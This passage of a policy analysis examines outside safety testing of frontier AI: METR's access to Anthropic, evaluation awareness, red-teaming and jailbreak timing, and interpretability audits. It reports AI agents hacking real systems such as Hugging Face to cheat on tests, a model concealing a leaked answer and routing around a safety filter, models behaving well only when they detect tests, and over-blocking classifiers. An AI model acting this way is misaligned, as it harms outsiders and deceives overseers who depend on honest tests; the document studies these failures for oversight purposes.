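Access improved in the autumn. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get almost the same use of its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors, as the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reported. They also received company hardware and a place to work, and Anthropic gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis. It kept the right to remove confidential information. The terms of three pieces of METR's work on Anthropic differ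 a good deal:

| METR's work in 2026 | What Anthropic provided | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Mythos 5.1, September | Ten business days with the model, benchmark scores, answers to questions | Could edit the summary; METR approved the final wording |
| Review on misalignment, October | The internal version of its August risk report | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing |
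| Assessment of AI research, November | The internal report and extensive unpublished data | Could redact; removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic said the November redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. This concern is real, since a detailed account of how a company automates its research might help competitors do the same. But the redactions also prevent others from checking METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might well have read it differently. METR could at least disclose that the redactions existed and how much its conclusions depended on them.

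### What a clean result is worth

Tests can miss a danger because the testers spent too little on them. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 2 per cent of attempts. If testers let it try ten times, they have an 18 per cent chance of seeing it succeed at least once. An attacker who pays for 200 attempts has a 98 per cent chance. Testers can also miss a danger if they stop a model after an hour when an attacker would let it work for a week. A company can then mistake what the model did on a small budget for the most it can do.

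Money could partly fix this failure, since it can buy computing power and skilled testers. Harder tasks are also in short supply. In June METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested before had failed, and METR could not set the bound. To do so by testing alone, it would have needed more hard tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects that last several weeks, partly because the model made poor choices about which information mattered. It also relied on past trends and a little further evidence from Anthropic. These are reasonable grounds for a judgment, but they are much weaker evidence than a test the model has failed.

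Five months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in METR's update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Testers must therefore spend more each year to learn the same amount.

More money helps less with the problem of models recognising tests. Invented scenarios often look artificial, and a model that notices this may behave well only during the test. In its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that this problem might weaken the results of alignment tests. Anthropic also concedes in its August risk report that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

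Testers can learn almost nothing from a test that a misaligned model can recognise, as an invented example shows. Suppose they think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerously misaligned. A misaligned model that does not recognise their test would fail it nine times in ten, and an aligned model always passes. If the model cannot recognise the test, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 1 per cent. If a misaligned model would recognise the test nine times in ten and then behave well, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9 per cent.

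Researchers can make tests more realistic, for example by basing them on records of real use, or examine the model's internals for signs that it has detected a test. They can also monitor models in real use, where there is no test to detect, but this reveals problems only after they have begun.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The most detailed public check on a company's own tests is METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October. Anthropic's 186-page August report covers misaligned models, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. On misalignment, the company concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low as of July, and METR's best guess was that this conclusion was right.

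Anthropic argues that the risk is low because its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act in secret, its tests indicate that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and its monitoring and security would probably limit the harm if a model did misbehave. METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It put much less weight on the safeguards or on the training meant to make the models behave well.

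METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, which makes their failure to find one less reassuring.

The argument that a model isn't capable enough to pose much risk also gets weaker with each new model, and testers already struggle to say what a model's limits are. If the next model's abilities exceed what METR can measure, the main reason for calling the risk low will be gone. Anthropic would then have to rely on its evidence about alignment and safeguards, the part of its case that METR found least convincing.

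Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as fairly lightweight, and they had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it asked for no redactions. METR made only small changes to wording and method after the company's comments, and its conclusions stayed the same. The review is therefore credible as an opinion on how well Anthropic argued its case, but it included no new tests of the models.

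Two other METR reviews dealt with automated AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on this threat. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the framing and coarseness of its questions, and noted that well-judged answers to such questions are generally hard to get. METR had seen much more information by November, when its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

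If so, the warning came at least three months late. An early-warning threshold is meant to give a company time to prepare before the danger arrives, but outsiders did not say publicly that this one might have been crossed until the company had used the models all summer. METR judged that the delay did no catastrophic harm this time, but a similar delay would matter more for a model whose risk was not low.

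### Did a result change anything?

No institute or company seems to publish a count of the releases that changed because of a test. AISI's total of 30 tested models, like the number of METR's reviews, measures only how much testing was done. Finding changed decisions requires looking for cases where a decision-maker gave a test result as the reason.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives one such account in a reply to a critic, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He says that the company has very strong biological safeguards because it saw worrying results in uplift trials, and that it had also seen and blocked what may have been attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. He counts these safeguards among the measures that cost Anthropic a good deal commercially. In his defence, he also cites the delay of the company's Mythos model.

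This is better evidence than a company's promise to test, because it connects a kind of test result to a protection that customers can see. But it comes from an interested party, in an argument about his company's record. Mowshowitz accepts that the measures were costly, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to act in several of the cases Amodei lists. Attempts at misuse might have led to the same safeguards without any trial. Companies also run or commission many uplift trials, so a grant-maker or a government can't claim all the credit for the findings.

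Outside tests of safeguards have a clearer record of leading to repairs, because a developer can fix a specific flaw within days. A finding that a model is too capable is harder to act on. The company may have to give up months of sales, and it must usually make that decision alone while its competitors go ahead. Leaving aside any legal duty, none of the testing arrangements described above requires the company to act. AISI and METR can publish criticism and advise against a release, but the company can release the model anyway.

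Testing can also influence governments. On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They believed, with great uncertainty, that on the present course "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They could not say how far the process would go or whether AI could eventually improve itself without people.

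Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and set out four principles: people must keep control of AI at every level, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check them, and AI should serve good ends. Byrne (2026) prints the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham suggested that the experts might work inside the companies, much as METR's staff now do at Anthropic. He planned to take the principles into Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

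Within a day, AISI's warning had reached someone who could act on it, but how much it changed is less clear. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned Burnham, said that a parliamentary report had set out many of the same principles two weeks earlier. Burnham also credited talks with other leaders and with AI companies, some of which had told him that intervention was needed. The principles don't yet bind any company. Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had just redacted much of an evaluator's evidence, and asked whether the companies would go along with the principles. Burnham described his conversations with them but announced no power to make them comply.

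The letter may still have had an effect that a test of a single model could not. A government without its own testers would have had to rely on the companies' claims about how fast AI was advancing, or wait for academics with less access. AISI's budget partly pays for advisers who have access to the models and don't sell them.

### When tests caused harm

In 2026, several tests of dangerous abilities did damage outside the laboratory. AISI reported in August that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, which their task did not call for. The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of test runs, the agents misused that access.

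AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026), staff then tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations in real time, and reconsidered the design of the tests and the computer environments they run in. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, helped. AISI could then resume most of its testing, with further security work still to come.

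AISI's highest-risk cyber tests were still suspended on 22 September, when Anthropic and OpenAI launched their new models, so the institute could not have given those models its full set of tests before release even if the White House had not intervened. The repairs may also make the tests underestimate the danger. An agent without internet access can't attack strangers, but it also lacks tools that a criminal would give it.

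Anthropic reported similar incidents, in which its agents left their test environments to cheat on tasks, according to METR's account in The Decoder. The company wrote to Congress that the cases in which Claude had hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration and did not point to misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, according to the critic whose list Mowshowitz quotes.

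The largest known incident happened in July at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into its systems to steal the answers. Earlier accounts had described one or two agents, but an outside investigation, which METR published on 26 August, found that roughly 700 had directly attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board as they tried to work out how to beat the test.

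Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* notes that they spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from the company. METR and Redwood are nonprofits funded largely by grants and donations, so philanthropy in effect paid for an inquiry into one of the world's richest AI companies. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day and might have reached similar numbers without outside investigators. But a company has reasons to describe its own accidents favourably, as Anthropic did at first in its letter to Congress.

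Three people on site for six days cost very little compared with other AI safety spending. They most needed OpenAI's permission to enter the building, see the records and publish.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports the researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If the agents' own tendencies are part of the cause, stronger controls address only part of the problem, and someone also has to find out why the agents tried to get past them.

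METR has proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of misbehaviour by their agents and investigate the worst cases in depth, including what drove the agents and how training produced those drives. Ideally, independent researchers would run the investigations or at least review them, The Decoder reports. METR's study of the four companies has already documented dozens of incidents. Such records would also give testers examples of how agents behave when they don't think anyone is testing their honesty, which invented scenarios can't provide.

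## Red-teaming: finding faults in safeguards and repairing them

In red-teaming, a developer lets people attack its model or the protections around it, and then repairs the faults they find. The steps from spending to lower risk are easier to follow for red-teaming than for tests of what a model can do. The money pays for attacks, a successful attack reveals a fault, and the testers can repeat the attack after the repair to see whether it still works. Only the last step, from a stronger safeguard to a lower risk of catastrophe, can't be observed.

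### The repair cycle

Companies usually protect a model with several safeguards. They train it to refuse dangerous requests, run separate monitoring models called classifiers that block harmful exchanges, and ban the accounts of people who keep trying. One layer can stop what another misses (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). If three layers each missed one dangerous request in ten, and their errors were independent, only one request in a thousand would get past all three. But layers can share a weakness, in which case three may be little better than one.

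Testers look mainly for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. Someone who wants to make a weapon needs correct answers to many questions, so a single harmful answer is of little use.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one round of this work. In May 2025 AISI's testers began attacking the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. They reported faults, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers attacked again. The two teams met about once a week until both products were out in August. In response to more than a dozen detailed reports from AISI, OpenAI changed the products' configuration, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some classifiers. By the end, building a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off so many alarms that OpenAI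 would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished.

CAISI staff found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites and software on a user's behalf. They at first thought the weaknesses were useless to an attacker, but after further analysis they built an attack that took over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day.

Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its classifiers, before and after release. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company patched individual faults, but one universal jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards to resist the whole class of attack. Beaumont says AISI's biosecurity work with the two companies found dozens of vulnerabilities, but he doesn't say how many the companies repaired.

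AISI can't order companies to fix the faults it finds. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, said in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies "try to fix it, report something back to us." These repairs are still among the best-documented cases of AI safety spending changing a decision, because the companies have linked specific fixes to specific findings.

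### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI measures the strength of a safeguard by the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 10 minutes on the earlier system, because a publicly known attack still worked. It took more than seven hours on the later one and required a new attack. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations.

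That figure comes from one pair of systems, and AISI doesn't name them or say whether the same company built both. This matters because safeguards also differ a great deal between companies and between subjects, as Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, told an audience of researchers:

| What AISI compared | Quicker to break | Slower to break | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | about 40 |
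| One model, other harmful subjects against biological misuse | 10 minutes | about 5 hours | about 30 |
| Recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | about 5 hours | about 10 |

If different companies built the two systems in the top row, some of the 40-fold difference may not be due to progress over time. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". He still regards the change as real progress and says he would have been very happy to hear of it six months earlier.

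Seven hours is also only one working day, and a hostile government or a well-funded group could easily pay an expert for that long. The safeguards delay a skilled attacker, but AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. With these jailbreaks, a protected model answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards.

An outsider would probably need longer than AISI to develop an attack. OpenAI switched off its account bans for AISI's testers, gave them a version of the model without some of its guardrails, and let them read the reasoning of its monitoring models. AISI also expects a novice to need far longer than its own experts to develop a similar attack. But once someone has developed an attack, they can share or sell it, and anyone who gets it can bypass the safeguard in minutes until the developer notices.

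Expert hours may also become a poor measure of a safeguard's strength as attackers automate their work. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software does most of the searching, a safeguard that once took a day of skilled labour to break may instead require mainly computing power.

Attackers are more likely to succeed if they can try repeatedly. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who got ten tries at a prompt injection, an input designed to get round a model's safeguards, succeeded about half the time in tests of models released up to mid-2025. If the tries were independent, each would have about a 7 per cent chance of success, and the chance that at least one of fifty succeeded would be about 97 per cent. A developer that bans an account after a few alarms can prevent those fifty tries, unless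 the attacker opens new accounts.

### Breaks and repairs in 2026

AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied for the test. The seven-hour figure from 2025 is not a direct comparison, because it was for biology, the subject that companies defended best. If the cyber safeguards of 2025 were as weak as those for most other subjects, six hours was a large improvement.

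OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem in the version it supplied kept AISI from checking the final result, so the public has only OpenAI's claim that the repair worked. OpenAI also reports that the launch version blocked every serious jailbreak that other outside testers had found and verified, which is good evidence that the safeguards stop known attacks but weak evidence that they would stop new ones.

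AISI broke the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 within hours for single exchanges and within days for longer tasks, according to Anthropic documentation cited by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed another jailbreak soon after the launch, and that Anthropic said it was not a real one. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards, and the US government banned the model for about two weeks in June.

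This consequence was far bigger than a patch, but the fault may have been minor. The Decoder reported that, after the investigation, Anthropic said many weaker models could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for the Amazon researchers. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model in the comparison could do the same, including much smaller ones. If that is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, though it also conceded that a model nobody can jailbreak is "probably impossible".

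Anthropic trained a new classifier before the government lifted its controls on 30 June. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the company said CAISI had tested the new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong". The company also admitted that the new classifier blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

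Blocking harmless requests can raise risk, because people who repair software ask many of the same questions as people who attack it. Anthropic deliberately blocks some safe requests to catch more of the dangerous ones, and it widened this margin for Fable 5 compared with earlier models. OpenAI gives verified defenders fuller access to its models' cyber abilities, which hinders defenders less but makes identity checks part of the safeguard.

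The dispute over Fable 5 also showed that there was no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed a five-level scale that takes into account how far a jailbreak extends an attacker's existing abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can discover it. A jailbreak that reveals only what other tools already provide gets the lowest rating, so the same fault could be critical one year and trivial a few years later, once other tools have caught up. AISI's measure, by contrast, covers how hard a jailbreak is to find but not what the attacker gains from it.

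### How much of this is AISI's doing

All the parties describe the work as a success, and all benefit from saying so. CAISI says its own research and AISI's led to "concrete security improvements" at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the two companies thank the institutes for helping to strengthen their products.

AISI attributes the progress mainly to companies adding classifiers, training models to resist attacks and repairing jailbreaks quickly. More capable models were hardly any harder to break, so a company that wants strong safeguards has to pay for them. In data from a public contest that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, a model's score on a general science test explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well it resisted attacks.

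AISI was also one of many testers. OpenAI's other checks on its biological safeguards included more than 5,000 hours of testing in three campaigns, and Anthropic pays members of the public who report faults. Others would surely have found some of the same faults without AISI, though perhaps only after release, when attackers could have used them.

The overlap between the teams' findings would show how much each team adds. Suppose AISI finds 12 faults, the company's own testers find 40, and 8 are on both lists. AISI has then added 4 faults that the company missed. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of the total number of faults. AISI found 8 of the company's 40, or a fifth, so its own 12 are perhaps a fifth of the total, which would be 60. The two teams together have found 44, which leaves about 16 undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because faults that are easy for one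 team to find are usually easy for the other. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports the overlap in its account of the work, although both must have the lists.

Even where AISI finds nothing new, it can compare companies, which no company's own team can do. AISI states two aims in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, one of which is to improve governments' understanding of AI's risks.

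Philanthropy pays for some repairs more directly. SecureBio, a nonprofit with a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, gave AI companies lists of dangerous biological topics to remove from training data. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *2025 in Review* that the lists were used in designing several frontier models. A model that never learned something dangerous can't reveal it, even to an attacker who defeats every other safeguard.

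### What an attacker can do instead

Stronger safeguards reduce catastrophic risk only if they stop people who would otherwise have succeeded. AISI's times measure how long it took to get a model to comply, not whether its answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them. Someone who got a correct answer would still need materials, equipment, laboratory skill and enough secrecy to avoid arrest.

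There is some evidence that models help with part of this in biology. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If one in five succeeded with the internet alone, a figure chosen for illustration, just over half would succeed with a model. AISI also reports that novices with a model's help have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. Neither result measures the chance of a working weapon, but both suggest that models give novices real help that a safeguard could block.

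Skilled attackers may benefit as well. In the documentation for Fable 5, Anthropic says it thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. These groups are also best able to spend days on a jailbreak.

An attacker can also choose the least protected model that is capable enough. If one company's model takes seven hours to break and an equally capable rival's takes 30 minutes, doubling the seven hours doesn't slow the attacker. In August 2026 The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that testers at the nonprofit FAR.AI had broken two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with hundreds of universal jailbreaks. A funder who wants to reduce misuse may therefore achieve more by improving the weakest safeguards than the strongest. But the companies with the weakest safeguards may also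 be the least willing to work with testers.

### Models that nobody can repair

The repair cycle fails for open-weight models because the developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. Users who run the model themselves can also disable its monitors and cheaply remove its training to refuse. Some of these models have little protection to begin with. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

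AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains the two measurements behind AISI's estimate that open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber ability. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on 70 short tasks and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. AISI considers the longer figure less reliable because it had fewer simulations than tasks. Attackers who wait for open-weight models also save money. One long run cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.

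The gap could widen again, since AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in two closed models in April 2026. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. CAISI (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In an attack on a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no defenders or security software.

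Safeguards on closed models therefore mostly delay the danger. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders can repair software and governments can prepare. Suppose that a new ability brings a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe in every month that anyone can use it freely, and that safeguards prevent 80 per cent of this danger for six months, until an open-weight model has the same ability. The safeguards then reduce the total risk by about half a percentage point. If the delay shrinks to three months, the benefit halves. Once the delay ends, the monthly risk returns in full, except where defenders have used the time to reduce it.

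Open-weight models can help defenders too. The Next Web reported that Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Developers could also remove dangerous material from the training data before they release a model. AISI tested this on open-weight models of proteins and reported in October 2026 that it worked without removing much else, but that users might be able to undo it with further training.

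The case for red-teaming against loss of control remains as strong, because the danger there comes from a company's own model and the company can still repair its safeguards. AISI has begun to red-team the monitors that frontier companies use to watch AI systems inside their own organisations. Those monitors are just as useful when a competitor's model is open-weight. But a model that helps to write a company's software may be able to read the monitors' code, whereas an outside attacker has to get past them without seeing how they work.

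## Interpretability tools: checking a model from the inside

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, so it could expose dangers that behavioural tests, such as evaluations and red-teaming, miss. That would help most with loss of control, because a model that detects a test may behave well only until the test ends.

### How to read a model's numbers

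A language model turns each piece of a text into a list of thousands of numbers and passes the list through dozens of layers, each of which adjusts the numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a prediction of what comes next. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. They change with the text, while the model's weights stay the same after training.

Neurons do much of this computation. Each neuron uses the list to compute a single number, its activation a, and then adds a × w to the list, where w is a fixed pattern of numbers. A neuron that responds to ships might, for example, make words about the sea more likely.

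Researchers can also look for a concept in the list as a whole, and the simplest tool for this is a probe. To build a probe for lying, they run the model on examples of honest and dishonest answers and record the activations. Suppose the list had only two numbers, which averaged (1, 2) for honest answers and (4, 2) for lies. The difference is (3, 0), so only the first number helps to distinguish lies from honest answers. The probe multiplies each number in a new list by the matching number in this difference and adds the results. A typical honest answer scores 3 and a typical lie 12, so the probe could count anything above 7.5 as a lie. A new answer with activations (3.5, 7) scores 10.5, so it would count as a lie.

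A probe finds only what its builders look for, and they need labelled examples of it. A sparse autoencoder works without labels. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of patterns and rewrites each list of activations, h, as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a pattern, called a learned feature, and each f is that feature's strength in the text. Training penalises the autoencoder for errors in the sum and for using many features at once, so nearly all the f's are zero for any given text. Researchers, or another AI model, then read the texts in which a feature is strongest and give that feature a label such as "fictional content".

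A feature's label is a guess, which researchers can check by steering the model. They add the feature's pattern to the model's activations, or subtract it, while the model runs. If the label "fictional content" is right, subtracting that feature's pattern should make the model treat a made-up story as real.

Steering could reveal an aim that a model's behaviour does not show. Two models might both refuse, during a test, to delete evidence of their own misconduct, though one would refuse anywhere and the other refuses only because it has recognised the test. The second model's refusal depends on something in its activations that marks the situation as a test, so its answer should change if researchers use steering to suppress that signal.

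### Auditing before release

Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, in what it believed was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that staff trained an autoencoder on a middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. On tests of misbehaviour, several of the ten features that had grown most related to fake or fictional content. Staff then chose fourteen patterns connected with tests, fiction and simulation, and subtracted them one at a time while the model took the tests again.

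| Test | How often the model said it was in a test | Misaligned actions, unaltered model | Highest rate with one pattern subtracted | Older model, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented temptations | over 80% | 0 | 8–9% | about 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0 | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | – |

Behavioural testing alone would have been misleading on the 100 temptations. As a rule of thumb, no failures on 100 prompts implies a true failure rate below 3 per cent. The altered model's rate was 9 per cent, which is a reason to doubt that the clean score would carry over to real work.

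However, the 8–9 per cent figure is the highest of fourteen results, most of which were between zero and 5 per cent. Anthropic had also tuned the strength of the subtraction to get a large effect without garbling the output, so the figure is not an estimate of how the model behaves in real use. Subtracting ten random features produced no misaligned actions, which suggests that the effect was not simply the result of strong interference. It is harder to rule out that some of the patterns mix awareness of tests with ethical caution, in which case subtracting them would remove both.

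Even in the worst case, the new model did no worse than its predecessor. When it misbehaved, it mostly went along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic also found no growth in features related to deception or secrecy, though it called these experiments "far from airtight". The company released the model and concluded that its tests needed to be more realistic. The audit changed how much Anthropic could infer from its tests, but there is no sign that it changed the release.

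Internal evidence has since become a regular part of Anthropic's assessments. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic combined autoencoder features with attribution graphs, which trace how features lead to one another and to the output. By November the company was scoring whole test transcripts for signs that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Claude Mythos 5.2 showed such signs in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, and objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The Sonnet 4.5 audit had estimated this effect. Without such an estimate, a reader can't tell how far to discount the good results.

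### Searching for a planted secret

Auditors of a real model have no known answer to check their findings against. If they find nothing, the model may be harmless or their tools may have missed something. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a secret into a model and asking others to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues had teams search for an objective they had trained into a model. To measure the value of internal tools, some teams must have them while others can only talk to the model. All teams also need the same access to the training data, since a simple search of it may reveal the secret.

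In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked for planted faults in open-weight models. Some had backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a trigger. Others misbehaved broadly after training on a narrow kind of bad example, and others had picked up a trait from another model's output even though that output never mentioned the trait. Comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the original model helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour.

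This is encouraging, but the auditor had a copy of the model from before the fault and knew that any change came from a short, narrow round of training. During ordinary training, a hidden aim would develop alongside thousands of useful changes. A company could still compare early and late versions, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, but it would have far more differences to sort through.

Shone and Dunlap also examined models that had gone through "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about hacking. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it. Someone who only asked such a model questions about hacking would have found that it could no longer answer them, and a company might have published the weights on that basis. Anyone who downloaded the model could then have tried to bring the knowledge back, so evidence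 from inside a model is relevant to misuse as well as loss of control.

### Diagnosing a failure

When a model misbehaves, its developer needs to know why, because accidents and deliberate deception need different fixes. In April 2026 Anthropic published several investigations into why early versions of Claude Mythos Preview had misbehaved. In one case, the model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad and returned the answer. The model then submitted that answer but widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion.

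No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, but features connected with cheating became strongly active once it had the answer. This suggests that the model found the answer by accident and then tried to hide that it had. Much of this was visible without internal tools, though, because the model wrote in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

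Internal evidence added more in a case where the text looked innocent. A safety filter had stopped the model from putting a dangerous setting into a program, and the model planned to leave a gap where the user could add it. The plan didn't mention concealment, but features related to secrecy and evasion were active as the model wrote it. Anthropic also used an activation verbaliser, a model trained to summarise activations in ordinary sentences, and its summaries suggested that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as tracking the act of getting round a check, without any belief that this was wrong. An investigator with only the features could easily have accused the model of bad faith. However, Anthropic warns that the verbaliser may invent details.

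Even when researchers know which features matter, it may not be obvious how to fix the behaviour. Anthropic found that pushing the model towards calm made it more likely to take destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked, while pushing it towards frustration or paranoia made it stop and reason. In one case, strengthening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" led the model to refuse the task rather than write more unsafe code.

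The tools were also poor for tracing where the misbehaviour came from. Anthropic had trouble linking changes during training to particular features. In some cases it had more success with a simple text search of the training data for phrases and commands that appeared in the misbehaviour. Such a search costs almost nothing, so diagnosis should probably start with one.

### Watching a model at work

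A developer can also monitor a model's activations and flag cases where a suspicious feature becomes strong. Anthropic first did this on a large scale while training Mythos Preview. It regularly sampled the model's work and flagged any sample in which a feature linked to deception, unsafe behaviour or cheating was stronger than in 99 per cent of a comparison set. Another Claude model sorted the flagged samples into groups so that staff could set aside those in which the model was only reading or writing about deception. People then reviewed the most worrying groups. In one group, the model had searched the file system for the criteria used to grade it.

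Anthropic says it fixed some of the training problems it found through this monitoring. Of its published uses of interpretability, this is the closest to a case where the tools changed a decision, but the company doesn't say how many problems it fixed or whether ordinary transcript reviews would have caught them. Anthropic never trained the model directly on the readings. A model rewarded for keeping the "deception" feature low might learn to deceive in a way the feature doesn't register.

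The same method could run while customers use a model. It would add little computation, because the model computes its activations anyway and a probe needs only one multiplication for each activation it reads. False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose one task in 100,000 involves sabotage, and a detector catches 90 per cent of those cases but also flags 1 per cent of innocent tasks. Out of a million tasks, it would catch nine of the ten cases of sabotage and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real. A company would have to use other AI models to sort the alarms, as Anthropic did, and those models might share the faults of the one they are checking.

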